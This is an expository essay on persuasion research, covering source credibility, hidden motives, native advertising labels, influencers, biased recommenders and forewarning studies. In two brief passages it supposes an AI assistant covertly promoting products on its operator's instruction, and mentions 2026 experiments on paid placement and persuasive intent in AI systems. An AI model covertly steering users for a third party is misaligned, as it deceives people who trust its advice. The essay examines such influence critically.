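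Suppose that a glowing recommendation is three times as likely from someone with a hidden motive as from someone without one, for instance because the first kind of person gives one 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of a motive after the recommendation = odds before × 3

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a salesperson has a hidden motive, which is odds of 1 to 1. The salesperson's recommendation triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. With a friend, the listener starts at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. The same recommendation triples these odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. He treats it as equally strong evidence in both cases, but remains much less suspicious of the friend because he started out less suspicious.

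If his starting estimate of 5 per cent is accurate, he is right to trust his friend. Out of 1,000 friends, 50 would have a hidden motive. Those 50 would give 45 glowing recommendations and the other 950 would give 285, so about 14 per cent of the 330 recommendations would come from someone with a motive. If he suspected his friends as much as he suspects salespeople, he would put the figure at 75 per cent and reject a lot of honest advice.

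It can be sensible for a buyer to skip the inspection. Suppose a recommendation with a hidden motive costs him £60 on average, and he can avoid that loss by spending £10 worth of time checking prices and seams. If the chance of a hidden motive is 14 per cent, checking saves him about £8 on average, which is less than the value of his time. If the chance is 75 per cent, it saves him £45.

Now the shop starts handing out vouchers, which gives half of all friends a motive. A glowing recommendation from a friend now has a 75 per cent chance of coming from someone with a motive, but the man doesn't know about the vouchers and still puts it at 14 per cent, so he skips a check that would have saved him £45. His reasoning hasn't changed, and his years of good experience with his friend are real, but they date from when the friend had nothing to gain. The same thing could happen to people who have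 come to rely on an AI assistant if its operator later instructs it to promote a product.

Repeated recommendations could eventually make him suspicious. If his friend praises other things just as enthusiastically, and each recommendation is separate evidence about the friend's motives, his suspicion rises from 14 per cent to 32 per cent after the second and 59 per cent after the third. But by then he would already own three things he may not have wanted. He would also have to keep track of the recommendations, and people who trust a source may not be looking for a pattern.

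Speaking against one's interest is so effective because people with a hidden motive rarely do it. With the same numbers, they would give a glowing recommendation 90 per cent of the time and hold back only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for everyone else. An assistant who advises against a jacket would therefore lower the customer's suspicion from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent, slightly below his suspicion of a friend who praised one. But an assistant who knows this can criticise a cheap jacket to sell an expensive one. Criticism is then no longer rare among people with a motive, and a customer who takes it as a sign of honesty is underestimating how often they use it.

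### How much credibility matters, and for how long

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 54 sets of data from 18 reports. In each study, some people received a message from a credible source, others received the same message from a source that was not credible, and opinions were measured at least twice. The credible source was more persuasive by 0.35 standard deviations immediately after the message and by 0.21 about two weeks later. If opinions follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.35 means that a random person who heard the credible source would be more persuaded than a random person who heard the other source about 60 per cent of the time. If the source made no difference, this figure would be 50 per cent.

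Results vary widely between audiences, which the average does not show. Each cell in the table gives the difference immediately after the message, followed by the difference at the later test.

| | Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | High knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion | 0.75, then 0.35 | 0.46, then 0.29 |
| Existing opinion | 0.33, then 0.19 | 0.24, then 0.16 |

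Credibility had the most influence on people who had no opinion and little knowledge of the subject. Among people who already had an opinion, knowledge did not reliably change its effect. Repetition of the message followed a similar pattern. Among people without an opinion, the initial difference due to credibility was 0.78 when they received the message once and 0.53 when they received it repeatedly, perhaps because repetition gave them more chances to consider it.

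Trust in a friend should therefore have the greatest effect on a man who has never bought a wool jacket and has no view of the brand. He is also the least likely to notice if his friend's advice is poor.

The large initial effects faded fastest. Among people without an opinion who received the message once, the effect fell from 0.78 to 0.27. In studies that also tested the message without naming a source, the effect of that version fell by only 0.07 over the same period. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people with little other information had used credibility as a shortcut, and that opinions formed this way don't last.

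These results only partly support the idea that people who care less about a topic rely more on the source. Among people with an existing opinion, the source's influence did not depend on whether the message affected their immediate interests. Only two datasets covered people who had no opinion but for whom the topic was important, so that comparison provides little evidence. The analysis also excludes Chaiken's experiments, which did find a difference, because her report lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect size.

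The analysis is also limited in what it can show about suspicion. The studies varied credibility as a whole, so some of the effect comes from expertise rather than trustworthiness. They also rarely varied the strength of the arguments, which is how Priester and Petty measured scrutiny. But source effects on opinions do appear in more recent work with realistic materials. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Heinbach et al., 2020) reports that an invented article about superfoods changed people's attitudes more when it seemed to come from the website of the broadsheet *Süddeutsche Zeitung* than from that of the tabloid *Bild*.

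### When the motive comes out

Suppose the man finds out about the voucher the next day. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's results suggest that he will consider his friend less sincere and the praise less informative, just as participants did when they learned that the lawyer was speaking to people who already agreed with him. According to the Macmillan textbook, people who know in advance that someone intends to persuade them are less convinced by the arguments if they care about the issue.

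But a known motive does not always make a speaker less persuasive. Wood describes a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that compared a speaker who took the position people expected of him with a speaker about whom people had no expectations. The first speaker was slightly less credible but equally persuasive. Bill Johnston had an obvious, though hardly dishonest, motive when he recommended himself for the scholarship, and readers still placed him on the trustworthy side of the scale.

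People may also forgive a motive that they share. In *When research is me-search* (2021), participants judged a researcher studying veganism who either was or was not personally affected by the topic. The personal stake had no reliable overall effect on how credible they expected the findings to be. Participants with favourable views of veganism expected more credible findings from the affected researcher, while those with unfavourable views expected less credible ones, and the negative effect was larger. A personal stake can suggest experience and commitment as well as bias, which makes it easier to forgive than a secret payment.

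Trust can also raise a claim's credibility when suspicion does not lower it. The 2020 study *Source memory for advertisements* asked people to rate the credibility of product claims that came from an advertisement, a trustworthy product-testing source or no named source. They rated the tester's claims higher than the others, but rated advertising claims no lower than claims without a source. The advertising label may not have made people more suspicious, or they may have already assumed that unattributed claims came from advertisers.

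The speakers in all of these experiments were strangers whom participants only read about. Participants therefore had no friendship to lose and no long record of honest advice to weigh against new information about a speaker's hidden motive. Evidence about advisers who disclose a conflict of interest comes closer to the man's situation.

Even if he discounts the praise at first, he may accept it later. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested whether people who suspect a communicator's motives initially reject a message, then accept it as they forget who it came from. They gave people identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. For a message about atomic submarines, the difference in persuasion between the two sources fell from 0.83 to 0.17 in four weeks, as calculated by Kumkale and colleagues.

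*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) explains that in research on this effect, trusted sources lost influence over time, while distrusted ones kept theirs or gained slightly. People could still name the distrusted source when asked, but it seems the source no longer came to mind when they thought about the topic. Across the studies reviewed, this delayed persuasion was stronger when the arguments were convincing and when people learned of the reason for doubt only after hearing the arguments.

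A reminder of the source can bring the doubt back. Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that a credible and a less credible source initially differed by 0.35 in persuasion. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.75 among people reminded of the source and 0.02 among the rest. So the man may stop believing his friend's praise when he hears about the voucher, but a month later think again that the shop sells good jackets.

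## Paid messages in forms that people take for neutral

The man believed his friend's praise because he trusted his friend. People can also miss a motive when they know nothing about the source, because the message comes in a form they don't associate with selling. Suppose the man had read an article headlined "Why wool is back" on a news site a week before he went to the shop. A jacket maker had paid for it, but he took it for news because it looked like news.

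People learn from experience what advertisements look like. Many appear in a box at the edge of the page or have a logo, a price or an instruction to buy now. Readers use these features to separate advertising from everything else on the page, often before they have read a word. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, consumers have become good at ignoring ordinary display advertisements online. But readers may take an advertisement without the usual features for ordinary content and never wonder who paid for it. In Campbell and Kirmani's terms, the form of a message affects how accessible the motive is, so a banner brings selling to mind more readily than an article with a headline and byline.

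People can recognize ads by their appearance only as long as advertisers keep to familiar forms, and advertisers have an obvious reason to try others. Native advertising is the industry's name for paid messages that take the form of the content around them. Often only a label distinguishes them from that content.

A label can fail because readers don't see it, don't understand that words such as "presented by" mean that a company paid, or understand this and don't care, perhaps because the article is useful. Readers who miss or misunderstand the label may not recognise the advertisement, while those who understand it and don't mind have recognised it and coped without resisting. A larger label can help readers who would have missed it, and plainer words can help those who would have misread it. Neither is likely to change much for readers who don't mind, and they may be right that the article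 is worth reading.

People can also miss advertising in search results, because the results look like a machine's ranking of what is most relevant. RetailWire's *Online shopping deception* reports research by the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, that found 20 per cent of people had clicked on a product or service in search results without realising it was an advertisement. People can report only the cases they found out about later, so the true share may be higher. The figure also combines people who missed a label with people who misunderstood one. A 2026 bookshop experiment on AI assistants used paid placement in search results as a comparison condition.

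### Advertisements that look like articles

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two experiments to test whether the wording and position of a label help readers recognise a native advertisement. According to the University of Georgia, where both worked, participants in the first experiment read a page with two stories. One was editorial content, and the other was an advertisement in the form of an article that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The researchers made twelve versions of the advertisement by combining four wordings ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three positions (the top, middle and bottom of the article).

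Only 17 of the 242 participants, or 7 per cent, identified the article as advertising. Those who saw a label containing "advertising" or "sponsored" were seven times as likely to do so as those who saw "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is imprecise because so few people recognised the advertisement. If half of the participants saw each kind of wording, about 15 of the 17 would have had a clear label and 2 a vague one. One more person in the second group would have lowered the ratio to about five. The safer conclusion is that clear wording helped but still left nearly nine in ten of the readers who saw it unaware. Pergelova and Hachey (2023), in *#Sponsored*, report recognition rates of 2 to 11 per cent in this research and call the number of consumers who recognise such advertising staggeringly low.

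This first experiment measured recognition, so it can't separate readers who overlooked the label from those who read it but didn't know what it meant. The second tracked readers' eye movements. When the label was at the top, 40 per cent of readers looked at it. When it was in the middle, 90 per cent did, and when it was at the bottom, 60 per cent did. Overall, 17 per cent identified the article as advertising.

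Together, these figures show that missing the label was only part of the problem. If the three groups were the same size, 63 per cent of readers looked at the label. Almost three-quarters of those readers did not recognise the advertisement, even assuming that everyone who did recognise it had looked at the label. Some may have glanced at the label without reading it, since eye tracking records where people look, not what they take in. Others presumably read it but did not connect it with paid advertising.

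Wojdynski and Evans found that the label's position affected recognition partly because it affected readers' visual attention. Labels in the middle or at the bottom worked better than labels at the top, although the US Federal Trade Commission recommended the top for native advertisements in print. Readers may skip the top of a page on their way to the story. The label's design may also explain the result, since Netimperative, a trade publication, mentions that the label in the middle of the story was in an outlined box, which may have drawn the eye as much as the position did.

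In a later experiment, reported in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman extended Wojdynski and Evans's research to compare online news publishers with legacy ones, which had established reputations before the web. They again found it hard to disclose native advertising effectively. They also tried inoculation, in which people learn about a persuasion technique before they meet it. This made readers more likely to recognise the advertisement, much as priming had made Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers more suspicious.

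Amazeen and Muddiman measured how readers reacted to the advertisement as well as whether they recognised it as one. Readers' attitudes towards both legacy and online publishers became less favourable, and they judged both to be less credible. Attitudes towards the online publishers worsened more, and the researchers suggest that legacy publishers may benefit from their reputations. The reputation that makes a paid article convincing could therefore also soften the reaction when readers find out that it is paid for.

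Many people who notice the word "sponsored" do not realise that it means paid advertising, according to four earlier publications cited by Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017). A reader could reasonably think that a sponsor supports the news site the way a bank supports a football club, without any say in what the article contains. Amazeen and Wojdynski also report that a label's prominence, position and wording, and the presence of the sponsor's logo, can all affect whether readers recognise an advertisement, though results for clearer wording have been mixed.

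Publishers make labels harder to learn by inventing their own terms. Pergelova and Hachey mention "T Brand Studio" and "Content Solutions", which give little hint that someone paid for the content. Learning one publisher's term doesn't help a reader on another site. Wojdynski expected that recognition might change as native advertisements lost their novelty and people became more attuned to disclosure. But new names and formats would slow that learning.

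Some readers recognise native advertising and like it. In research that Pergelova and Hachey describe, 23 per cent of participants felt deceived by it and 17 per cent enjoyed the experience and the content. These figures measure how participants felt about native advertising, not whether they noticed or understood it. Wojdynski and Evans found that recognition generally led to less favourable evaluations, so readers who recognise native advertising are generally not indifferent to it.

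### Influencers and one-sided familiarity

The man also follows a hiker who posts photographs of her walks, complains about her knees and has told her 80,000 followers about her divorce. In one post she wears a wool jacket and writes that she has hardly taken it off all month. She is a social media influencer, someone who has built an audience by posting regularly and whom companies may pay to promote their products.

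Someone who has followed an influencer for three years may feel that he knows her, even though she does not know he exists. Researchers call this one-sided familiarity a parasocial relationship, and they first described it in audiences of broadcasters and film stars. Social media strengthen it because influencers talk about ordinary life in the first person and may even answer a comment. Followers tend to see an influencer as a peer and to take her praise for a jacket as personal taste.

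Her advertisement for the jacket adds to this effect because it looks like her other posts, with a photograph, a caption and a joke about her knees. He has seen hundreds of posts in which she wasn't selling anything, so he reads this one as another post about her life. If a shop posted the same photograph, he would recognize it as an advertisement immediately.

*A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Barari, Eisend and Jain, 2025) combined the results of 135 experiments from 71 papers that compared influencers with other ways of endorsing a brand. Influencers had more effect than the brand's own posts, celebrities or computer-generated influencers on both engagement, such as likes and comments, and people's intention to buy. The results suggest that influencers persuade people by seeming credible and attractive. Small and medium-sized influencers increased engagement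 more than large ones, which had more effect on intention to buy.

The comparison with brand posts comes closest to testing what happens when an advertisement looks like a personal opinion. But the speaker differs as well as the form, so the comparison can't show how much of the influencer's advantage comes from followers failing to notice the advertising. A well-liked influencer might outperform a brand even if every follower knew about the payment.

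Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, cast a wider net, with 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. They looked at what makes some posts and influencers more effective than others:

| Outcome | Strongest influence |
|---|---|
| Attitudes and engagement | How far followers identify with the influencer's community |
| Intention to buy | How informative and enjoyable the post is |
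| Actual purchases | How much the influencer communicates with followers |

Communication had the strongest effect on purchases, which is notable because an influencer who answers comments makes a one-sided relationship feel mutual. But Pan and colleagues had few results on actual purchases and sales, so most of the evidence concerns what people say they think or would do. Many of the underlying studies are also surveys. Someone who already loves wool jackets may be more likely to join the hiker's community and to buy what she wears, without either causing the other.

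Pan and colleagues found that these characteristics also work indirectly, through persuasion knowledge and source credibility. Earlier research in their review suggests that when influencers share personal details and interact with followers, the followers use less persuasion knowledge and are more willing to buy. A very large following makes people more aware of persuasion because it makes them think of the money involved. The hiker with 80,000 followers may therefore look less like a business than a star with eight million, even if both charge for posts.

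The platform may change how much a paid post stands out. Pan and colleagues expected persuasion knowledge to hurt marketing more on networks such as Facebook, where people go to keep up with friends, than on platforms such as YouTube, where they go to follow an interest. A promotion that interrupts a conversation between friends stands out more than a jacket video among other videos about jackets. Their results confirm that effects depend on the type of platform and product.

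The studies of disclosure that Pan and colleagues reviewed contradict one another. Some found that disclosing sponsorship worsened attitudes and lowered purchase intention, while others found the reverse. Both results are consistent with the persuasion knowledge model. A follower who reads that a company paid for the post may doubt what the influencer says about the product, but may also think her honest for mentioning the payment. Pan and colleagues expected the perceived honesty to outweigh the doubt. Pooled effects of sponsorship labels across advertising need separate treatment, partly because an influencer has a relationship with her audience that a newspaper's advertiser lacks.

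As with articles, the wording of the label affects whether people recognise the advertising. In research that Pergelova and Hachey review, "paid ad" led to more recognition than "sponsored", the abbreviation "sp" or no label. Instagram's standard "Paid Partnership" label also increased recognition, even though it appears at the top of the post, and Wojdynski and Evans found that readers often missed labels at the top of articles. Other research suggests that followers combine the label with cues such as how visible the brand is and what kind of influencer is posting. A logo across the hiker's chest would help the man interpret a label he might otherwise overlook.

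Pergelova and Hachey then asked why people who know that a post is advertising may still not resist it. They used focus groups and then a survey to study what happens after people see a disclosure. Their work therefore addresses one of the three ways a label can fail, which is that people see it but don't care. They identified three conditions that weaken the link between knowing a post's intent and resisting it: trust in the influencer, overconfidence and the influencer's transparency.

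A follower who trusts the hiker may assume that she accepts money only for jackets she likes. An overconfident follower may believe that he can see through advertising and is therefore safe from it, so he doesn't try to correct his first impression. An influencer who talks openly about her contracts can seem so frank that followers feel no need to doubt her, in which case disclosing the payment does little to reduce her influence.

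Whether such a follower is making a mistake depends on the influencer. If she turns down products she dislikes, her paid praise is still informative, and he would be worse off ignoring it. Pergelova and Hachey used focus groups and a survey, which can show that trust goes with lower resistance but not that trust causes it. People who don't mind influencer advertising may trust influencers more for that reason.

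They add that researchers often measure persuasion knowledge only as recognition of persuasive intent, although Friestad and Wright described something broader. A follower who ticks a box to say that a post was an advertisement may feel cheated or may not mind, and a study that measures only recognition does not distinguish between the two. Pergelova and Hachey's survey therefore also measured how morally appropriate respondents considered such advertising.

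### Recommenders before chatbots

When the man looks for a jacket online, he answers questions on a shop's website about his budget, the local weather and how much weight he is willing to carry, and then gets a ranked list of jackets. The list looks like the result of a calculation, and because he supplied the information, he has reason to see it as an answer to his own question. The page shows no author, speaker or sponsor, so it has few of the cues that usually make people think of a motive.

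*Double Agents*, which Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2006, describes how programs that recommend products work and whom they serve. These programs infer what a shopper wants from the preferences he reveals and sort the available products to match. Some have no stake in what the user does. Others are "double agents", which help buyers choose while also steering them on behalf of sellers. Häubl and Murray's examples include a car adviser from General Motors and Amazon's personalised store. They compare these programs with sales clerks and car mechanics, whose advice people use because it saves time, even though they know it may be biased.

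Häubl and Murray tested how a recommender can steer people without making any claim about a product. In a controlled shopping experiment, they varied which product attributes the recommender used. All else being equal, an attribute mattered more in people's purchase decisions if the recommender included it. The effect could persist when people later chose without the recommender.

Suppose the website asks the man how waterproof his jacket should be and never mentions warmth. He thinks about waterproofing, the list ranks jackets by it, and he buys a waterproof one. The following month, he asks an assistant in a different shop about waterproofing first. A seller who makes a good margin on waterproof jackets could produce this result with accurate information and an honest ranking. Häubl and Murray offered three possible explanations for the effect. An obvious possibility is that shoppers take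 a question as a sign that the attribute matters to people who know about jackets.

Persuasion knowledge is of little use here because it concerns exaggerated claims, flattery and hidden payments, while the influence comes from which questions are asked. The survey question about flossing likewise influenced people without looking like persuasion. Häubl and Murray showed how a recommender can change preferences, but they measured what people chose, not whether they noticed or understood any attempt to influence them, so it is unknown which shoppers would have objected.

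Later research looked at recommenders that favoured certain products. UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018) describes a study by Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat in which a shopping site displayed promoted products before the others. When the recommendations appeared to follow from a shopper's own search criteria, shoppers chose lower-quality products and were more confident in their choice. When the site merely described the products as popular, shoppers were more likely to look beyond the first few pages.

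Personalisation thus removed a reason to keep searching. A shopper who sees a list of bestsellers knows that other people's needs may differ from his, so he looks further. A list presented as matching his own requirements seems to make that search unnecessary. Shoppers in this study were largely unaware that the site was using a biased list to steer them, which is different from accepting a result after overlooking or misreading a label.

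An obvious remedy is to warn people. Xiao and Benbasat (2015), in *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations*, tested warnings in an online experiment. They measured hits, where a shopper correctly identifies a biased recommender, and false alarms, where a shopper wrongly judges an honest one to be biased. Counting only hits could make a warning look successful when it had just made people suspicious of everything.

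That is roughly what happened with a simple warning, which increased both hits and false alarms. When the warning also contained advice on how to check for bias, hits went up and false alarms went down. The advice worked particularly well when it emphasised what shoppers could lose by ignoring it. Invented numbers for 100 biased and 100 honest recommenders show why the difference matters:

| | Biased recommenders that shoppers accuse | Honest recommenders that shoppers accuse | Share of accusations that are correct |
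|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Simple warning | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Warning with advice | 70 | 5 | 93% |

In this example, the simple warning doubles the number of biased recommenders that shoppers catch, but a third of their accusations are now wrong. Shoppers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling biased recommenders from unbiased ones. Signal detection theory, which Xiao and Benbasat drew on, treats suspicion and the ability to detect bias separately. Only the advice gives shoppers a way to tell whether a recommender favors their interests or the shop's.

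The result also helps explain why some people act on a warning and others don't. UBC News mentions earlier research by the same team in which shoppers who did not investigate the recommendations, even after a warning, were more likely to be misled. Some of these shoppers may not have cared about the warning, but if advice on checking improves detection, at least some probably cared and did not know what to do. Treating them all as indifferent would overstate how willing people are to let a recommender steer them.

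Checking a recommendation also requires something to compare it with. Benbasat suggests reading reviews on several websites or finding one from an independent tester such as *Consumer Reports*. A shopper who knows the ranking may be biased but stays on the shop's website can check it only against the shop's own information.

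## How far recognising persuasion reduces it

Failing to notice a biased ranking or a paid compliment matters only if noticing it would have changed what the person did. If the man would have bought the jacket even after hearing about his friend's voucher, trusting his friend made little difference. The case against trusted sources therefore depends on how much influence a message loses when people recognise it as persuasion.

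Eisend and Tarrahi's (2022) meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, pooled the results of many studies to examine how far recognising persuasion reduces its effect. Most research since 1994 had found that persuasion knowledge increases coping and makes people judge marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings varied considerably. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to any one shop or article, and the conditions behind the variation matter as much as the average.

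### What a warning does

Older research on warnings gives some of the clearest numbers. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which researchers told people that a persuasive message was coming. Everyone warned had reason to see the message as an attempt at influence, whereas readers of a sponsored article may never notice the label. The messages all argued against participants' existing views and were due within 15 minutes.

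In 20 experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. In 17 experiments that measured opinions after the message, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who heard it without a warning.

The early agreement looks odd, since nobody had yet made an argument. Wood and Quinn favour William McGuire and Susan Millman's 1965 explanation that people who expect to lose an argument give some ground beforehand so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift was 0.71 when the warning named an expert source and about zero when it named a peer. The shift also largely disappeared when the experimenter announced that the message had been cancelled. However, the studies with expert sources also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive and to use factual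 topics, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered. Still, a warning about a respected source can at first make people more inclined to agree.

The later resistance is modest, about as large as the immediate advantage that Kumkale and colleagues found for a credible source. As a correlation, the effect of a warning is about 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 that William Benoit found in 12 studies in 1998. In *How Much Have We Learned About Consumer Research?*, Eisend, Pol and colleagues (2024) found a larger average correlation of 0.28 across 222 meta-analyses.

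People who are warned may still be partly persuaded. In seven studies, people who received both a warning and the message ended up, on average, 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither. That average is uncertain, because an estimate that allows for differences between the studies ranges from -0.15 to 0.61.

Five of the studies made both comparisons, so we can roughly calculate how much of a message's effect the warning removed. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, warned people finished 0.54 below the unwarned group but 0.85 above the group that heard no message. Without a warning, the message therefore had an effect of about 1.39, and the warning removed 39 per cent of it. The same calculation gives 34 per cent for an experiment by Hass and Grady and 70 per cent for one by Romero and colleagues. The other two studies don't fit this pattern. In one,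 the warning made the message more persuasive, and in the other, the message seems to have put people off even without a warning.

Warning people that a speaker intended to persuade them was no more effective than telling them his topic and position. Resistance was 0.45 after warnings of intent alone, 0.42 after warnings of topic and position alone, and 0.39 after warnings of all three. Reactance theory predicts more resistance after an explicit warning of intent, because it threatens people's freedom more. The finding also fits poorly with an account based on motives, although people who hear that a speaker will argue against them can probably guess that he wants to change their minds. The finding makes it harder to predict the effect of disclosing that an AI system intends to persuade, which researchers tested in 2026.

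Nearly all of this evidence concerns opinions measured in the same session. Only one report in the sample had usable measurements from two weeks later, which Wood and Quinn left out because they had nothing to compare them with. Research on the sleeper effect, in which doubts about a source fade from mind, suggests that resistance may not last.

### Arguing back

The usual explanation for resistance after a warning is counterarguing. Suppose a student learns that a speaker is about to propose a compulsory final examination, starting this year. She thinks of reasons against it: she has passed her courses and has a summer job lined up. When the speaker says the examination will raise standards, she has an answer ready. A student who wasn't warned hears the same argument before thinking of any objections.

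If warnings work this way, they should affect people more when they have a reason to think about the topic, and less when they are too busy to think. Wood and Quinn tested both predictions. In the table, positive numbers mean that warned people moved towards the message, and negative numbers mean that they moved away from it or the message persuaded them less.

| | Opinion before the message | Opinion after the message |
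|---|---|---|
| Main group of studies | +0.37 | -0.38 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for participants | -0.31 | -0.92 |
| Topic with few consequences for them | +0.07 | -0.01 |
| Participants listed their thoughts after the warning | -0.02 | -0.64 |
| Another task distracted them after the warning | +0.60 | +0.20 |

In several experiments, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as replacing professors with teaching assistants, and varied whether it would start soon or years later. A warning produced strong resistance when the policy would affect the students themselves and none on average when it would not. Much of this difference comes from two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which found effects of -2.31 and -2.70 when the policy would affect the students. Without them, the gap is still large, with simple averages across the other four studies of -0.66 for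 policies that would affect the students and +0.03 for those that would not.

Distraction also had the predicted effect. When participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, their resistance disappeared, and the +0.20 in the table is not reliably different from zero. The early agreement persisted despite distraction, which suggests that it takes little thought. Resistance was stronger when participants listed their thoughts, but the difference from the main group was not statistically significant, and two of the three studies compared warned people with people who had heard no message.

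Time to prepare between a warning and the message helps only people who want to use it. Fransen and colleagues report that warnings work better with a delay, but Wood and Quinn found no benefit across their studies overall. In three experiments that varied the delay directly, all on topics that mattered to the participants, a delay of between 2 and 10 minutes increased resistance by 0.34.

These results fit counterarguing, but they don't prove it is the only process. A distracting task may simply make people forget the warning. People who list their thoughts may also spend the time reminding themselves why they hold their own view, without answering the other side's arguments. *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien, 2002) treats such bolstering as a separate strategy, along with disparaging the source, reacting with negative feelings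 and asserting confidence in one's opinion.

The man in the shop has never bought a wool jacket, so he has no opinion to defend and few facts to argue with. If resistance depended entirely on counterarguing, learning about the voucher would do little to help him resist. But he can discount his friend's praise as uninformative without knowing anything about wool. The forewarning experiments provide little evidence about this simpler kind of discounting, because they used messages that contradicted what people already believed.

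### Training people to spot false authorities

Warning people that persuasion is coming doesn't help them judge it. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to teach people which authorities in advertisements deserved their trust. A legitimate authority has relevant expertise, unlike an actor dressed as an expert or a celebrity with no special knowledge of the product.

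After the training, participants found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive. The training therefore helped them distinguish between the two rather than only making them more suspicious. Xiao and Benbasat's advice similarly helped shoppers identify biased recommenders without accusing honest ones of bias. In a second experiment, the training's effect extended to new advertisements, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

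The researchers suspected that many people would learn the rule and still not apply it to themselves. People who think only others fall for a fake doctor have little reason to check whether the doctor they are seeing is real. In a third experiment, the researchers therefore had some participants judge an advertisement with an illegitimate authority, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. These participants showed the most resistance, more than those who were simply told they were vulnerable.

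Nearly everyone can agree with a general statement that advertising fools people and assume that it describes somebody else. That assumption is harder to make after writing down a favourable opinion of an advertisement and learning a minute later what was wrong with it. The demonstration gives people a motive to use the rule, and Wood and Quinn's results suggest that the motive is as necessary as the opportunity. It may also counter the overconfidence that Pergelova and Hachey found among people who follow influencers.

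Sagarin and colleagues made people feel gullible and got more resistance. This is in some tension with the early agreement in the forewarning studies, which Wood and Quinn attribute to a fear of seeming gullible. One possible reason for the difference is that Sagarin's participants had just learned how to avoid the mistake next time, while people waiting for a highly persuasive expert had no such method and could protect their pride only by giving in early.

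Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, extended the approach to false scarcity, such as a claim that only a few jackets are left when the storeroom is full. The principle is the same, but each tactic needs its own rule, because learning to check an expert's qualifications doesn't teach a customer to check the stock. Neither lesson would have prompted the man to ask his friend about vouchers.

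### When persuasion knowledge makes a message more credible

Participants in Sagarin and colleagues' experiments became more receptive to honest authorities as well as less receptive to false ones. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found a similar effect in people who had received no training. They argued that people know which tactics to trust and which to distrust, so thinking about a tactic can improve their opinion of the advertiser.

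Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes research that began by asking more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics. In one survey, people scored each tactic on six positive and six negative traits. In another, they chose the single word that described it best. Consumers found promises to match a competitor's price or refund an unwanted product the most trustworthy. Limited-time offers and comparisons with unrelated objects, such as a precious jewel, were among the least trustworthy. The journalist Zach Schonbrun reports that people responded favourably to 13 of the 20 tactics, which surprised even marketers.

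The researchers then showed people an advertisement for headphones. They asked one group to consider why the company might have chosen its approach and the other to think about what they look for in headphones. When the advertisement quoted positive reviews from industry experts, people who had thought about the tactic were more likely to view the advertisement favourably. They were not more likely to do so when it featured testimonials from paid actors.

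The wording of the prompt was important. Earlier studies had often reminded people that marketers want to manipulate them, while Isaac and Grayson did not suggest a motive. A person who considers why a company would quote experts may conclude that it has good reviews to quote, and those reviews are evidence about the headphones even though the company is using them to sell.

People who thought about the company's approach may have liked the advertisement more because they noticed its best argument, the expert reviews, without using any knowledge of persuasion. They presumably paid more attention to those reviews than people thinking about sound quality or price did. This would also explain why drawing attention to paid actors didn't help.

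The result contradicts a common summary of the persuasion knowledge model, that people who recognise persuasion resist it, but not Friestad and Wright's model itself. A target who copes by forming a sound opinion of the product and the seller may come to view them more favourably. Recognising a tactic can change its meaning in either direction. For example, a refund offer can look like a formality until the customer considers that a shop selling bad jackets could not afford to make it.

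The model was easy to mistake for a theory of resistance because researchers mostly studied tactics that people dislike. If studies concentrate on flattery, hidden sponsors and exaggerated claims, recognition will nearly always look harmful to the persuader. The choice of tactics may explain some of the variation that Eisend and Tarrahi describe, since the effect of thinking about a tactic should depend on the tactic.

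For the same reason, recognition offers less protection than it seems to. Grayson suggests that price matching may be more credible because customers can verify it more easily than a claim about which coffee a celebrity drinks. But people respond to how honest a tactic seems, and a company can quote the only good review out of ten. A customer who asks himself why the company quoted an expert may mistakenly trust it more. Similarly, advice from a friend is among the most credible forms of recommendation, so the man would probably be reassured if he thought only about the form. He would need to know about the voucher to have a reason to doubt his friend's advice.

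### Problems in measuring recognition

Researchers cannot observe recognition directly, so they usually measure it by asking people. Suppose a study shows people an advertisement written as an article about wool, then asks whether it was trying to persuade them. Some readers will first consider this when they read the question. They may answer yes, and the researcher will count them as having recognised the advertisement.

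Asking participants about persuasion may change the opinion of the brand they give afterwards. *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies* (2014) found that reminding people of a situation in which someone had tried to influence them increased resistance as much as an explicit warning did. A questionnaire about persuasion may act as such a reminder. Asking for the opinion first avoids this problem, but people who have just given the brand a low rating may then justify it by saying that the article was manipulative.

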